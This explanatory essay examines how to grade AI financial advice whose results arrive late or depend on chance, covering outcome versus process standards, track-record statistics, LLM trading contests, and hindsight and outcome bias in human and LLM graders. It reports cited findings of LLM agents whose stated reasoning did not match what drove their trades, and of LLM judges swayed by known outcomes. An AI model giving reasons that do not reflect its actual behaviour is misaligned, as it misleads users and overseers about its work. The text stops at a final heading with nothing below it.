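# Grading AI advice when its consequences arrive late or remain uncertain

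## Why is advice hard to grade when its consequences come late?

Advice is easy to grade when its consequences come quickly, as with directions to a railway station. It is much harder to grade advice about a pension, an investment or a long course of medical treatment, because the result may take decades to appear and chance affects it throughout. A grader can look at what happened to the person who took the advice or at how the adviser arrived at it, and the two can lead to opposite grades. People have long confused them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people fail to tell fortune from wisdom.

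Suppose that in 2026 a 45-year-old has $100,000 of retirement savings in a cash account. She describes her position to an AI assistant, and it tells her to move the money into a diversified share fund, which holds small stakes in companies around the world, and to leave it there until she retires at 67. She follows the advice, but she won't see the result until 2048.

People already act on advice of this kind. Wealth Professional's *Two thirds of AI users already take money advice from chatbots* relays a New York Times account of a 32-year-old who found that her 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, was invested as if she had retired in 2015. She used ChatGPT to reset the fund's target date to 2060 and raise her share allocation to 80%. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey in which three-quarters of US adults had sought financial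 guidance in the past year. Of those, 18% had asked an AI tool, which is roughly one in seven of all US adults.

The assistant in such cases is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developer then usually applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators rate sample answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they rate highly. The model tailors its advice to details the user types in, such as her age, savings and worries. A robo-adviser, the older kind of automated adviser, typically gives every client a set questionnaire and assigns a portfolio by formula. An LLM needs no set questionnaire, so its advice depends heavily on what the user thought to mention. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) accordingly treats the value of such advice as depending on the model, people's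 questions, and effects that build up over a lifetime. It also cites studies in which LLM advice varied at random or shifted with the client's demographic details.

### What a grader can know, and when

On the day, a grader can read the whole conversation and check whether the assistant asked about debts, money she might need soon, and how she would react to a large fall. The grader can also check the fund's charges and compare the recommendation with the historical record, which is fairly extensive. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) found in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that since 1900 shares had outperformed both bonds and bills in all 21 countries with continuous investment histories. Bills are short-term loans to governments, and their return is a reasonable stand-in for the return on cash. In the United States, a dollar in shares grew to $3,296 after inflation, while a dollar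 in bills grew to $1.80.

US data makes shares look safer than they have been across developed countries. UBS (2026), in *What should investors do with cash in 2026?*, tells investors that stocks beat cash in every 20-year holding period since 1926. But UBS sells investments, and a century contains only five 20-year periods that don't overlap. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, simulated 30-year investments using about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including wars, hyperinflations and stock exchange closures that earlier researchers had often left out. They estimated a 12.1% chance of losing buying power, compared with 1.2% using US data alone. Their starkest example is Japan, which had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989. Japanese shares lost 9% over the next 30 years, or 21% after inflation, so a Japanese saver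 would have done better keeping banknotes.

Cash is also risky over long periods. A companion paper, *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021), estimated the chance of a loss after inflation over 30 years at 12.6% for domestic shares, 4.1% for a portfolio of foreign shares and 36.9% for bills. At horizons of 20 and 30 years, domestic shares also did better than bills across the whole distribution of results. The 5th percentile result was higher for shares than for bills, and the same was true at higher percentiles. The advice therefore looks sound on the day it is given for someone with 22 years to wait, as long as nothing in her circumstances rules it out. But the assistant should have mentioned that it also carries a real chance of disappointment.

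A year later, the grader's only new fact is the balance. A drop to $80,000 would be almost no evidence that the advice was bad, and a balance of $120,000 would be equally weak evidence that it was good. The Irish Times' *Stocktake* reports a Barclays study in which UK shares beat cash in 69% of two-year periods over 119 years. In the other 31%, shares did no better than cash even after two years. The saver is also 46 and doesn't need the money, so it can stay invested.

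The result will be known by 2048, but the range of possible outcomes is wide. In 30-year simulations by Anarkulova and colleagues, a tenth of investors in domestic shares ended with less than 82 cents of buying power for each dollar they put in, half ended with less than $4.06, and a tenth ended with more than $15.76. On a $100,000 investment, the lowest and highest of those figures come to $82,000 and nearly $1.6 million. She is investing for 22 years, not 30, which makes a loss after inflation somewhat more likely, though a worldwide fund should make it less likely. The 2026 transcript a grader reads will be the same whichever of these sums she retired on.

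### Four separate difficulties

The most obvious difficulty is delay. A developer who wanted to learn from this saver's retirement would have to wait until 2048, decades after users had abandoned the model that needed correcting. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) call this the pre-realization evaluation problem. An AI system produces its investment rationale at once, but the returns that would confirm or refute it arrive months or years later. They point out that an investment case can look wrong for two quarters and turn out right over five years.

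Even when the consequences of advice finally arrive, they still depend partly on chance. Statistical models split a result into a prediction and a residual, and Amstat News (2026) treats the prediction as the decision process and the residual as luck. In the 30-year simulations, the average payoff for domestic shares was $7.45 per dollar invested. An investor who ended with 82 cents per dollar followed the same plan as everyone else but had a residual of minus $6.63. Sawant (2026), in *High-Stakes Personalization*, observes that profit and loss seems like a usable grade because it is exact, but is too noisy to serve as one.

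Grading advice also requires knowing what would have happened to the same person under different advice or none, which nobody ever observes. In the savings case, anyone can use past interest rates to work out what $100,000 in cash would have become, but not what she would have done with it. Without the advice, she might have moved into shares at 50 anyway, or spent it all on a kitchen. The assistant could also have recommended many other things. Dimson and colleagues found that a blend of 60% shares and 40% bonds had never lost more than half its real value since 1900, while shares and bonds on their own had several times lost more than 70%. Perhaps she would have held such a blend through a crash that scared her out of a pure share fund. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, treats separating the effect of advice from market movements that would have happened anyway as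 the central challenge of evaluating such advisers over long periods.

Some advice never produces a clear result, sometimes because people don't follow it. Fortune (2025) reported an Intuit Credit Karma survey in which two-thirds of adults who had used AI for financial advice said they had followed it, so no result will test the advice given to the other third. Advice about risk can be hard to grade even when people follow it. Suppose the assistant also told the saver to keep six months' spending in cash in case she lost her job, and she never lost it. By 2048 the reserve would have protected her for 22 years, but it may look like a waste because the money would probably have earned more in the fund.

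### Two standards and four combinations

An outcome-based standard grades advice by what happened to the person who followed it. Under this standard, the same advice to two savers in the same circumstances can receive different grades because one retired after a boom and the other after a crash.

A process-based standard grades advice by how the adviser reached it, given the information available at the time. Market movements between 2026 and 2048 cannot change that grade, but a later discovery can if it concerns something the adviser could have known, such as that the fund's published charges were three times those of its rivals. Economists and lawyers call a judgement *ex ante* if it takes the standpoint before the result, and *ex post* if it takes the standpoint after. A grader who applies an ex ante standard in 2048 has to set aside 22 years of knowledge.

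Process grading also needs something to measure the process against. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes the question of whether a decision agreed with some benchmark of results or labels from the question of whether the decision maker combined probabilities and preferences in line with a stated rule. His example of such a rule is expected utility. For each option one lists the possible consequences, multiplies the value of each to this person (u) by its probability (p), and adds up:

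expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The best option is the one with the largest sum. The calculation includes every balance the saver might have ended up with, but doesn't depend on which one she actually got. Her circumstances affect the value given to each balance. A one-in-eight chance of real loss matters far more to someone with no other pension than to someone who owns a house and will have a guaranteed income, so the same fund can be right for one and wrong for the other.

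Crossing the quality of the advice with the quality of the result gives four combinations.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound advice** | The assistant checks her debts, her emergency reserve and her tolerance for losses, then recommends the worldwide share fund. She retires with four times the buying power she put in. | The assistant gives the same advice after the same checks. World markets do what Japan's did after 1989, and she retires poorer than she began. |
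| **Unsound advice** | The assistant asks nothing and tells her to put everything into one technology company. The company thrives and she retires rich. | The assistant asks nothing and tells her to put everything into one technology company. The company fails and she loses her savings. |

Whether we grade advice by its reasoning or by its outcome, sound advice that ends well passes and unsound advice that ends badly fails. The two standards disagree when a saver is well advised but unlucky, or badly advised but gets rich. Grading by outcome still has an obvious appeal, because savers want a comfortable retirement and good reasoning alone doesn't guarantee one.

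Two mental errors make it harder to keep the standards apart. Hindsight bias is believing, once one knows a result, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. A reviewer looking at the saver's losses in 2048 shows hindsight bias if he insists that anybody could have seen in 2026 that shares were too expensive. Another reviewer shows outcome bias if he accepts that the odds were good and that nobody could have known, but marks the advice down anyway. According to Baron and Hershey, hindsight bias changes how likely the grader thinks the result was, while outcome bias affects the grade even when the grader knows the true odds. Psychologists have produced both in experiments. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes that poker players use "resulting" as a disparaging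 term for judging a decision by how the hand came out.

Results are sometimes useful evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey accept this when graders don't know what the decision maker knew. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident, for example, can reasonably suspect a bad decision. The results of a series of similar decisions can also teach people about the odds. Neither exception helps much when grading advice to one saver, because the grader has the entire conversation and only one case.

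### Who is grading, and what they need

A court or an ombudsman (an independent official who settles complaints without a trial) looks at one person's case after the event and decides whether anyone owes that person compensation. This usually means judging the adviser's process to establish whether they breached a duty, such as recommending something suitable for the client, and then estimating the counterfactual to set the sum. Courts and ombudsmen also see a lopsided sample, because savers whose investments did very well don't file complaints. They mostly see advice that ended badly and must work out which of it was bad from the start.

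A developer testing or training a model has the opposite problem, with thousands of answers to grade and no results to grade them by. Having many outcomes would also help less than one might hope, because 10,000 people who move into the same fund in 2026 all live through the same market. Developers usually use past cases marked with the correct decision instead, but Helzner explains how luck can affect those marks too. His example is an insurer sorting claims into routine and complex. If a claim stays cheap, the file may record that the handler sorted it correctly, even when the handler misread it. Chang and colleagues don't see expert reviewers as a reliable alternative, since experts face the same wait and may be just as swayed by presentation. Sawant built a portfolio assistant, InvestMate, that takes a process-based approach to grading finished investments from A to F. A losing position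 that followed a sound rationale scores higher than a profitable one taken on impulse. He concedes that turning this into a formal measure remains an open problem.

Users have to decide today whether to rely on an answer, before its results are known. In Kemp's survey, no more than three in ten adults in the United States or Canada had even some confidence in AI as a source of financial guidance. Among those who do follow AI financial advice, 80% said it had helped their finances, according to Fortune's report on the Credit Karma survey. If the advice was about a pension, they could only be judging the first few months. Users can judge the manner of an answer immediately, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Sawant cites an experiment by Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues in which people preferred AI advisers with an extroverted personality even when those advisers gave them worse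 advice.

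## How much does a result reveal about the advice behind it?

A saver's loss is some evidence against her adviser, because bad advice loses money more often than good advice does. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often. Suppose half of all advice is sound, and that sound advice ends in a loss 20% of the time and unsound advice 35% of the time. A loss then raises the probability that the advice was unsound from 50% to about 64%. These percentages are made up, but the same calculation works with others.

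Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 500 are sound and 100 of those lose money. The other 500 are unsound and 175 of those lose money. That makes 275 losses, of which 100 followed sound advice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the same sum like this:

P(sound | loss) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.36

After a gain, the chance that the advice was sound is 400 out of 725, or 55%. So a grader who starts at 50% should move to 36% after a loss and to 55% after a gain. If the grader fails every adviser whose client lost money and passes every adviser whose client made money, 36% of the fails and 45% of the passes will be wrong.

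How much a loss reveals depends on how much more often unsound advice loses money than sound advice does. Suppose the advice started with a 50% chance of being sound, and sound advice normally loses money 20% of the time. If the unsound advice was to join a fraudulent scheme that ruins 95% of its investors, a loss lowers the chance that the advice was sound to 17%. In a market crash, sound advice might lose money 60% of the time and unsound advice 75%, so a loss lowers that chance only to 44%.

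How much a result reveals also depends on what the grader knew beforehand. Someone who has read the whole conversation and is 95% sure that the advice was sound should still be 92% sure after a loss. Results are therefore more useful to a grader who can't see the reasoning, as Baron and Hershey accepted.

### How many years a track record needs

One result is weak evidence, but a run of them is stronger, and the investment industry has a standard way to calculate how much stronger. An adviser's excess return is the return above some benchmark, such as the market as a whole. The information ratio divides the average yearly excess return by its volatility, meaning how much it varies from year to year. Firstlinks' *Making sense of performance statistics* gives the link to the t-statistic, the usual measure of whether a result stands out from chance:

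t = information ratio × √(number of years)

A record is conventionally taken seriously once its t-statistic reaches 2, because an adviser with no skill would get a result that far from zero only about one time in twenty. Reaching 2 takes (2 / ratio)² years. At a ratio of 0.5, which a Firstlinks article describes as worthy of respect over the long term, that's 16 years, and at 0.2 it's 100. In a table by the investment adviser IFA, beating the market by 2% a year with a volatility of 4% takes 16 years to establish, and beating it by 1% with a volatility of 6% takes 144.

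Even these figures understate how long the grader has to wait. An adviser whose true ratio is 0.5 will have an *average* t-statistic of 2 after 16 years, so about half of such advisers will still score below 2. Giving them an 80% chance of passing takes about 32 years.

The answer is also easy to misread. Firstlinks calculates that a ratio of 1 over a single year has a 17% chance of being a random outcome, falling to about 9% after two years and under 2% after five. Strictly, the 17% is the chance that a manager *without skill* would do that well. Bayes' rule is needed to turn that into the chance that a manager who did that well was lucky. If one manager in ten is skilled, and skilled managers reach a ratio of 1 in half of all years, then about three-quarters of the managers who reach it in a given year were lucky.

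Real data is about as noisy as the formula suggests. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran LLM trading agents on past market data and estimated each one's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles had earned. Over a year of trading, the standard error of alpha was about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14 points before anyone could rule out luck with the usual confidence. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) compared six simpler strategies, of the kind an adviser might recommend to an ordinary saver, and concluded that even twenty years of data couldn't resolve the differences between them.

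The formula assumes that one year's excess return is unrelated to the next. According to *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018), the square-root rule becomes questionable when returns are autocorrelated, meaning that good or bad periods tend to cluster. Firstlinks adds that the adviser shouldn't have staked everything on one concentrated bet, and that the team and its methods should have stayed the same throughout. An AI adviser will struggle to meet the last condition because a 16-year record would span several models.

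### Why a million clients can amount to three

An AI adviser has far more clients than any fund manager. But even if a million people follow its advice this year, a grader can't average over them instead of over many years, because they share a market and their results aren't independent.

Part of each client's luck is hers alone, such as the particular funds she already held, and part of it she shares with everyone else. Averaging over many clients cancels the private luck and leaves the shared luck untouched. Call the correlation between any two clients' excess results r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. If each result has variance σ², the average of N results has variance

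σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of n independent results would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample, the number of independent clients who would be as informative as the N real ones:

effective sample = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Number of clients | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.3 |

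If the correlation between clients' results is r, the effective sample never exceeds 1/r, however many clients sign up. With a correlation of 0.3, a million clients provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, and a hundred provide nearly as much. Pooling clients' results would still shorten the time needed to establish an information ratio of 0.2 per client from 100 years to about 30.

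The correlation could well be high, because clients of one model tend to get similar answers. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of live trading agents that the researchers' own company built. In the first, users put real money behind 3,505 agents that all ran on the same LLM and traded a dozen cryptocurrency tokens. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. In the second fleet, the researchers found that treating every trade as separate evidence made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, because trades opened on the same day share the same market. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the 6,400 completed trades in their main analysis carried roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The researchers now count market days instead of trades.

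A randomised control group can remove the shared luck, but only for some kinds of advice. Suppose a lottery assigns each client to adviser 1 or adviser 2. One can write a client's result as a + b × M + e, where M is what the market did, b is how strongly her savings respond to the market, a is whatever the advice adds regardless of the market, and e is her private luck. With large groups the private luck averages out, and the difference between the two groups is

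(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) × M

If both advisers leave their clients equally exposed to the market, b₁ equals b₂ and M disappears. For example, both might recommend a worldwide share fund, but adviser 1 picks a version that costs half a percentage point less a year. With 10,000 clients in each group, and private luck that typically moves each client's result by 15 points, the difference between the groups' average results has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The cheaper fund's advantage would show up within a year. The same design would work for advice about claiming an employer's pension contribution or paying off an expensive debt.

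It doesn't work for the main question in the saver's case, which was whether to hold shares or cash. There b₁ is close to 1 and b₂ is 0, so almost all of M stays in the comparison. A trial with a million people in each group would measure very precisely how shares did against cash between 2026 and 2048. But anyone could look that up, and it would still show only one of the ways those 22 years could have gone.

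### The cases a grader never sees

So far the grader has seen results for everyone who took the advice, which rarely happens. To see how much complaints can distort the picture, suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 pieces of advice, every client who lost money complains and nobody else does. The complaints file then contains 275 cases. It includes 100 pieces of sound advice and misses 325 pieces of unsound advice that happened to make money, which is 65% of all the unsound advice.

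A complaints file also doesn't show how many people received advice. If an AI adviser gives sound advice to a million people and 20% lose money, there are 200,000 potential complaints. If a local adviser gives unsound advice to 1,000 people and 35% lose money, there are only 350. Ranking the two by complaints would make the AI adviser look far worse, even though its advice was better. Dividing by the number of clients helps only if unhappy clients of both advisers are equally likely to complain. A market crash makes the problem worse because it produces many complaints when a loss is the weakest evidence of bad advice.

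Selecting only the winners causes the opposite error. Wang's agents chose from 56 companies that are among America's largest today. In 2020, holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies. That higher return required no skill, because the list includes only companies that stayed large. An AI provider that retired its worst models and advertised the records of the rest would exaggerate its skill in the same way.

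Trying many strategies and reporting only the best one is a related trick, and people often fool themselves with it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) corrects for this with the deflated Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is like the information ratio but measures returns against cash. The correction raises the threshold from zero to the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach by luck. With 545 trials over 139 trading days, the threshold was 0.26 per day, or about 4 when annualized. Firstlinks calls a ratio of 3 highly unlikely and advises investors who see one to investigate further. Barton and colleagues had to retract two claims that a particular group of their agents was the only profitable one, after they checked which days each group had traded on.

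### What live contests between models can establish

Several teams have had LLMs invest in live markets, where nobody can know the outcome in advance. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Every day, each model read the latest prices and news and decided how to divide its portfolio among 15 US shares and funds and cash. It did the same with ten contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a US recession.

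All 21 models made money on shares, with gains from 1.8% to 6.3%. On Polymarket, 17 lost money, and the worst lost 57.6%. How well a model did in one market was almost unrelated to how well it did in the other. GPT-4.1 had the best result on shares but lost a third of its money on Polymarket.

Twenty-one models produced 1,050 daily share portfolios over 50 days, but these amounted to far fewer independent bets. The models chose from the same 15 shares on the same days, and they all lost money when the market fell sharply on 10 October. Counting each day as one independent bet would give 50, which is probably still too many because all the days fell within a single ten-week period. The Polymarket contest had at most ten independent questions. Its contracts on whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent and whether Tether's dollar-linked token would lose its link were nearly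 the same bet.

These results are weak evidence of skill. GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio on shares was 2.64 a year, but fifty days is about a fifth of a trading year, so its t-statistic was 2.64 × √0.2, or roughly 1.2. The best of 21 models with no skill would typically reach about 1.9 if their results were independent. In Wang's data, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average over most of a year. In many of those runs, the seed changed only the made-up names given to the stocks. Scaled down to ten weeks, that variation would spread 21 copies of one model across about eight points, whereas the 21 different models in LiveTradeBench finished within 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different shares and rules, but it gives no reason to think that the ranking reflects ability.

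Yu and colleagues argue that the models weren't guessing randomly, because returns fell when the team recalculated them as if each decision had taken effect some days late. Returns did fall on Polymarket, but a two-day delay very slightly improved returns on shares. The contest is more convincing as a description of how the models behave. Llama 4 Scout always kept more than 20% in cash and GPT-5 almost always kept less than 10%, which a user could reasonably want to know.

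Other contests have produced rankings that contradict this one. GPT-5 came third of 21 on shares in LiveTradeBench. It came last of six in the first season of Alpha Arena, a real-money cryptocurrency contest that ended on 3 November 2025, turning $10,000 into $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week contest on US shares that began later that month, in which GPT-5 lost 1.0% and DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%. Jiang, Zou and colleagues attributed the gap to flaws in GPT-5's reasoning, such as following the consensus. Then, in a six-month contest with pretend money, ChatGPT came first with a gain of 77.8%, while DeepSeek gained 5.4%, according to a second-hand report based on a cryptocurrency news site, *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* (吳,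 2026). Model versions, markets and rules differed, so some of these reversals may be real. But seven weeks is much too short to support a theory of why one model reasons better than another.

Longer contests are rare. *LiveMACE* (2026) lasted about 30 days, and Alpha Arena's later round of four competitions lasted two weeks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of that round's 32 results were profitable. It also quotes the blogger Jim Moran, who has tracked 11 such arenas and considers most too short and noisy for firm conclusions. The median model made money in only two of the 11. Because these results come from several contests with different designs, they are decent evidence that LLMs aren't reliably good at short-term trading, but none of the contests tested whether a model gives a 45-year-old good advice about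 her pension.

### When results are good evidence

Results have an advantage over reviews of reasoning because they don't depend on the reviewer being right. A reviewer who shares an adviser's mistaken belief will approve the advice that follows from it.

The agents in Barton and colleagues' second fleet traded with borrowed money, mostly in practice accounts at live prices. If a trade lost too much, the system liquidated it, closing the position by force. To make the agents more careful, the researchers required them to work out how far the price could fall before this happened. Agents wrote the figure down in 45% of the turns in which they opened a trade. A grader reading the transcripts would probably have given them credit for this, but those trades ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Agents borrowed just as much whether or not they stated the figure,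 and the researchers concluded that stating it was a sign of an aggressive trade and did nothing to restrain it.

The liquidations also pointed to a fault that became obvious only across thousands of trades, since each trade might have looked reasonable alone. The agents typically took positions five times the size of the money behind them, whether the market was calm or volatile. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the calmest sixth of trades and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth.

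Wang's agents show a similar gap between the reasons they gave and what affected their returns. They cited news as a reason for 29% of their decisions, but when Wang removed the headlines, their returns changed by an average of 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A reviewer who praised an agent for reading the news carefully would have given it credit for something that made no measurable difference to the client.

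Results become good evidence when there are many of them, they are nearly independent, and they arrive before the adviser has changed. In the earlier example, advice loses money 20% of the time if it is sound and 35% if it is unsound. If one adviser gives advice of the same quality to 100 clients whose luck is unrelated, sound advice should produce about 20 losses and unsound advice about 35. A grader who fails the adviser at 28 or more losses will wrongly fail a sound adviser about 3% of the time and wrongly pass an unsound one about 6% of the time. These error rates are far lower than in the one-client case, even though each client's odds are the same. But the grader needs all 100 results, including those of clients who never got in touch again.

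Some financial advice comes close to this. It becomes clear within months whether a tax form was filled in correctly, or whether a transfer incurred a penalty that the assistant said it wouldn't, and neither result depends on the stock market. Short-term forecasts can qualify too. According to Business Standard, the investment firm Intelligent Alpha has ten AI models predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ChatGPT got 68% right in the last quarter of 2025. If that came from 100 independent forecasts, it would be 3.6 standard errors above coin-flipping. An investment adviser with an information ratio of 0.5 would need about 52 years to build a record that strong. But coin-flipping may be too easy a comparison, because if most estimates moved the same way that quarter, a model that always predicted that direction would also have scored well above 50%.

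## Does knowing the result distort the judgement?

With the odds used above, a grader who is 95% sure that some advice was sound should still be 92% sure after a loss. Most people lack the discipline to adjust their judgement so little. In experiments, people have shown both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

### What people do when they know the ending

The classic work on hindsight bias is *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975) by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Participants read accounts of events that could have ended in several ways, such as a war in the 1810s between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told some of them nothing about the ending and told each of the others that a particular ending had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told, even when it was false, and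 hearing it changed which facts in the account they thought had mattered.

Fischhoff then asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending overestimated what others who hadn't heard it had known. This last task is very close to that of someone reviewing the saver's case in 2048, who has to decide what an adviser could have foreseen in 2026.

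Baron and Hershey studied outcome bias in five experiments. Participants read about medical decisions and money gambles, then rated the quality of the thinking or the competence of the decision maker. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still gave higher ratings when the result was good. Some participants were asked whether results should count and said no, yet their ratings showed the same bias.

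*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of Baron and Hershey's medical cases with a much larger group, 2,058 Americans, as part of a survey of more than 500 questions. In the case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated that decision from -3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one), and rated it again about four weeks later.

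| | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk of death | 8% | 2% |
| Average rating, first time | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Average rating, four weeks later | 1.64 | 1.04 |

The stated risk was 8% in the version that ended well and 2% in the version where the patient died, so the two groups didn't judge identical decisions. Without the operation, the man could expect ten more years. If the higher life expectancy applies to patients who survive surgery, the operation offered him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years in the first version and 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 years in the second. The physician whose patient died had therefore taken the better gamble, but he got the lower mark. A grader who ignored the outcome would have rated him higher, so the gap of 0.78 probably understates how much the outcome affected the marks.

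Assuming equal group sizes, the published statistics imply that the difference of 0.78 is about 0.6 of a standard deviation. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the success would give the higher rating about two times in three. In the second round, the same people saw the same version again, so it doesn't independently confirm the effect, but it does show that the effect wasn't a passing mood. Even after a death, the average rating stayed on the favourable side of zero. Knowing the result mostly moved people from "correct" towards "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable". In a pass-or-fail review of an adviser, a shift of that size could change the verdict in borderline cases but not in clear ones.

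### When a bad result is fair evidence

One could argue that the participants were being sensible. The stated 2% covers everyone who has the operation, and the participants never see the patient's file, so a death might be evidence that this patient was frailer than most and that the physician should have noticed.

This objection has some force. Suppose, as an invented example, that one physician in ten overlooks warning signs, and that 6.5% of these physicians' patients die in surgery, compared with 1.5% for the other nine. The overall death rate is then 2%, as stated. After a death, the chance that the physician is one who overlooks warning signs rises from 10% to about 33%, so a reader who accepted the 2% figure could still reasonably think worse of the physician. The bypass question can't prove on its own that people are making a mistake, although the large difference in stated risk makes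 it harder to believe that they are reasoning this way.

Money gambles are a better answer to the objection. If a bet pays out on four balls in five and someone draws the fifth, the loss reveals nothing about the person who accepted the bet, because the odds were stated before the draw. Baron and Hershey found the effect in gambles too. Their participants even judged a choice more favourably when the option the person had turned down went on to do badly. In the saver's case, this would be like praising the assistant for recommending shares because cash happened to do terribly for 22 years.

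In real reviews, a bad result sometimes brings a relevant fact to light, so a grader can't ignore everything learned since the advice was given. Such a fact counts only if the reviewer can name it and show that the adviser could have known it on the day. A fall in world markets in the 2040s doesn't count, but it does count that the fund's published charges were three times those of its rivals, or that the client had said she would need the money for a house in 2029. The reviewer can also check whether the same fact would have counted against the advice if she had retired rich. The high charges should count either way, and a reviewer who would have overlooked them in a rich client's file is letting the loss affect the grade.

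*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether LLMs can spot wording in news articles that biases readers, makes a similar distinction. It counts a passage as hindsight bias if it presents the result as having been obvious all along, with phrases such as "anyone could have seen this coming". It treats a passage as legitimate if it reports a real disagreement at the time and then adds that the critics turned out to be right. A supervisor could apply the same distinction to a reviewer's written reasons, though a reviewer can learn to avoid the phrases and still be biased.

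### Do language models share the fault?

Developers increasingly use LLMs to grade answers because LLMs can mark thousands of them cheaply. The evidence that LLMs show hindsight bias is mixed, and the two largest direct tests produced conflicting results.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases in business settings, with 1,000 test cases for each bias. In the hindsight cases, independent evaluators had estimated a quantity and described their estimate in words, and the model had to work out their figure. In one version the model was also told the true value, which the evaluators hadn't known. The score runs from -1 to 1 and is positive if learning the true value moves the model's answer towards it. The average was 0.33, and all 20 models scored above zero, from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model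 to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A program that answered at random scored 0.01.

These scores are hard to interpret, because the objection from the bypass case applies here too. Competent evaluators tend to make estimates close to the truth. If the true figure was 80%, it's reasonable to guess that their estimate was high, and a model that shifts its answer upwards may be using a good clue. The test shows that knowing the truth affects the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect is error. The scores also come from models that are now old.

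*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a tighter test on newer models. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. A model first estimated how likely each sequel was. In a separate conversation, it read that one of them had happened, but was told to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make its second estimate for that sequel higher than its first.

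Jhang formally tested for this upward shift in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none showed it. Their estimates fell a little on average. Statistical bounds put the fall at no less than 0.3 points out of 100 in one Gemini setting and no less than 2.4 in the other. Jhang doesn't claim to know why. The models may have seen the situations before, since they came from a public dataset, and the wording of the question may have played a part.

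The instruction to set the result aside somewhat reduced its influence. When Jhang removed the instruction and otherwise asked the same question, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for the higher setting of Gemini. Malberg and colleagues gave no such instruction, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show that newer models are free of the problem. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing patients' timelines shifted their judgements according to the result. That task is closer to reviewing advice than judging everyday situations is.

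Jhang's result also offers only limited reassurance because it averages upward and downward shifts, and a grader can be right on average while being wrong about nearly every case. Something like this happened in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). The paper mentions hindsight bias only as background, and its experiments concern race, gender and users' opinions, but its models, like a reviewer, must answer as if they hadn't seen a fact they were shown.

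Researchers adapted an earlier dataset by Tamkin and colleagues into 65 scenarios that call for a yes or no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with versions for each combination of two genders and four races. They compared the model's answers with those it gave when race and gender were omitted. Telling the models to ignore race and gender partly reduced the average favouritism towards particular groups, but moved individual answers further from those given when the details were omitted. Comparing only group averages would therefore have made the instruction look modestly successful.

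### Outcome bias in AI judges

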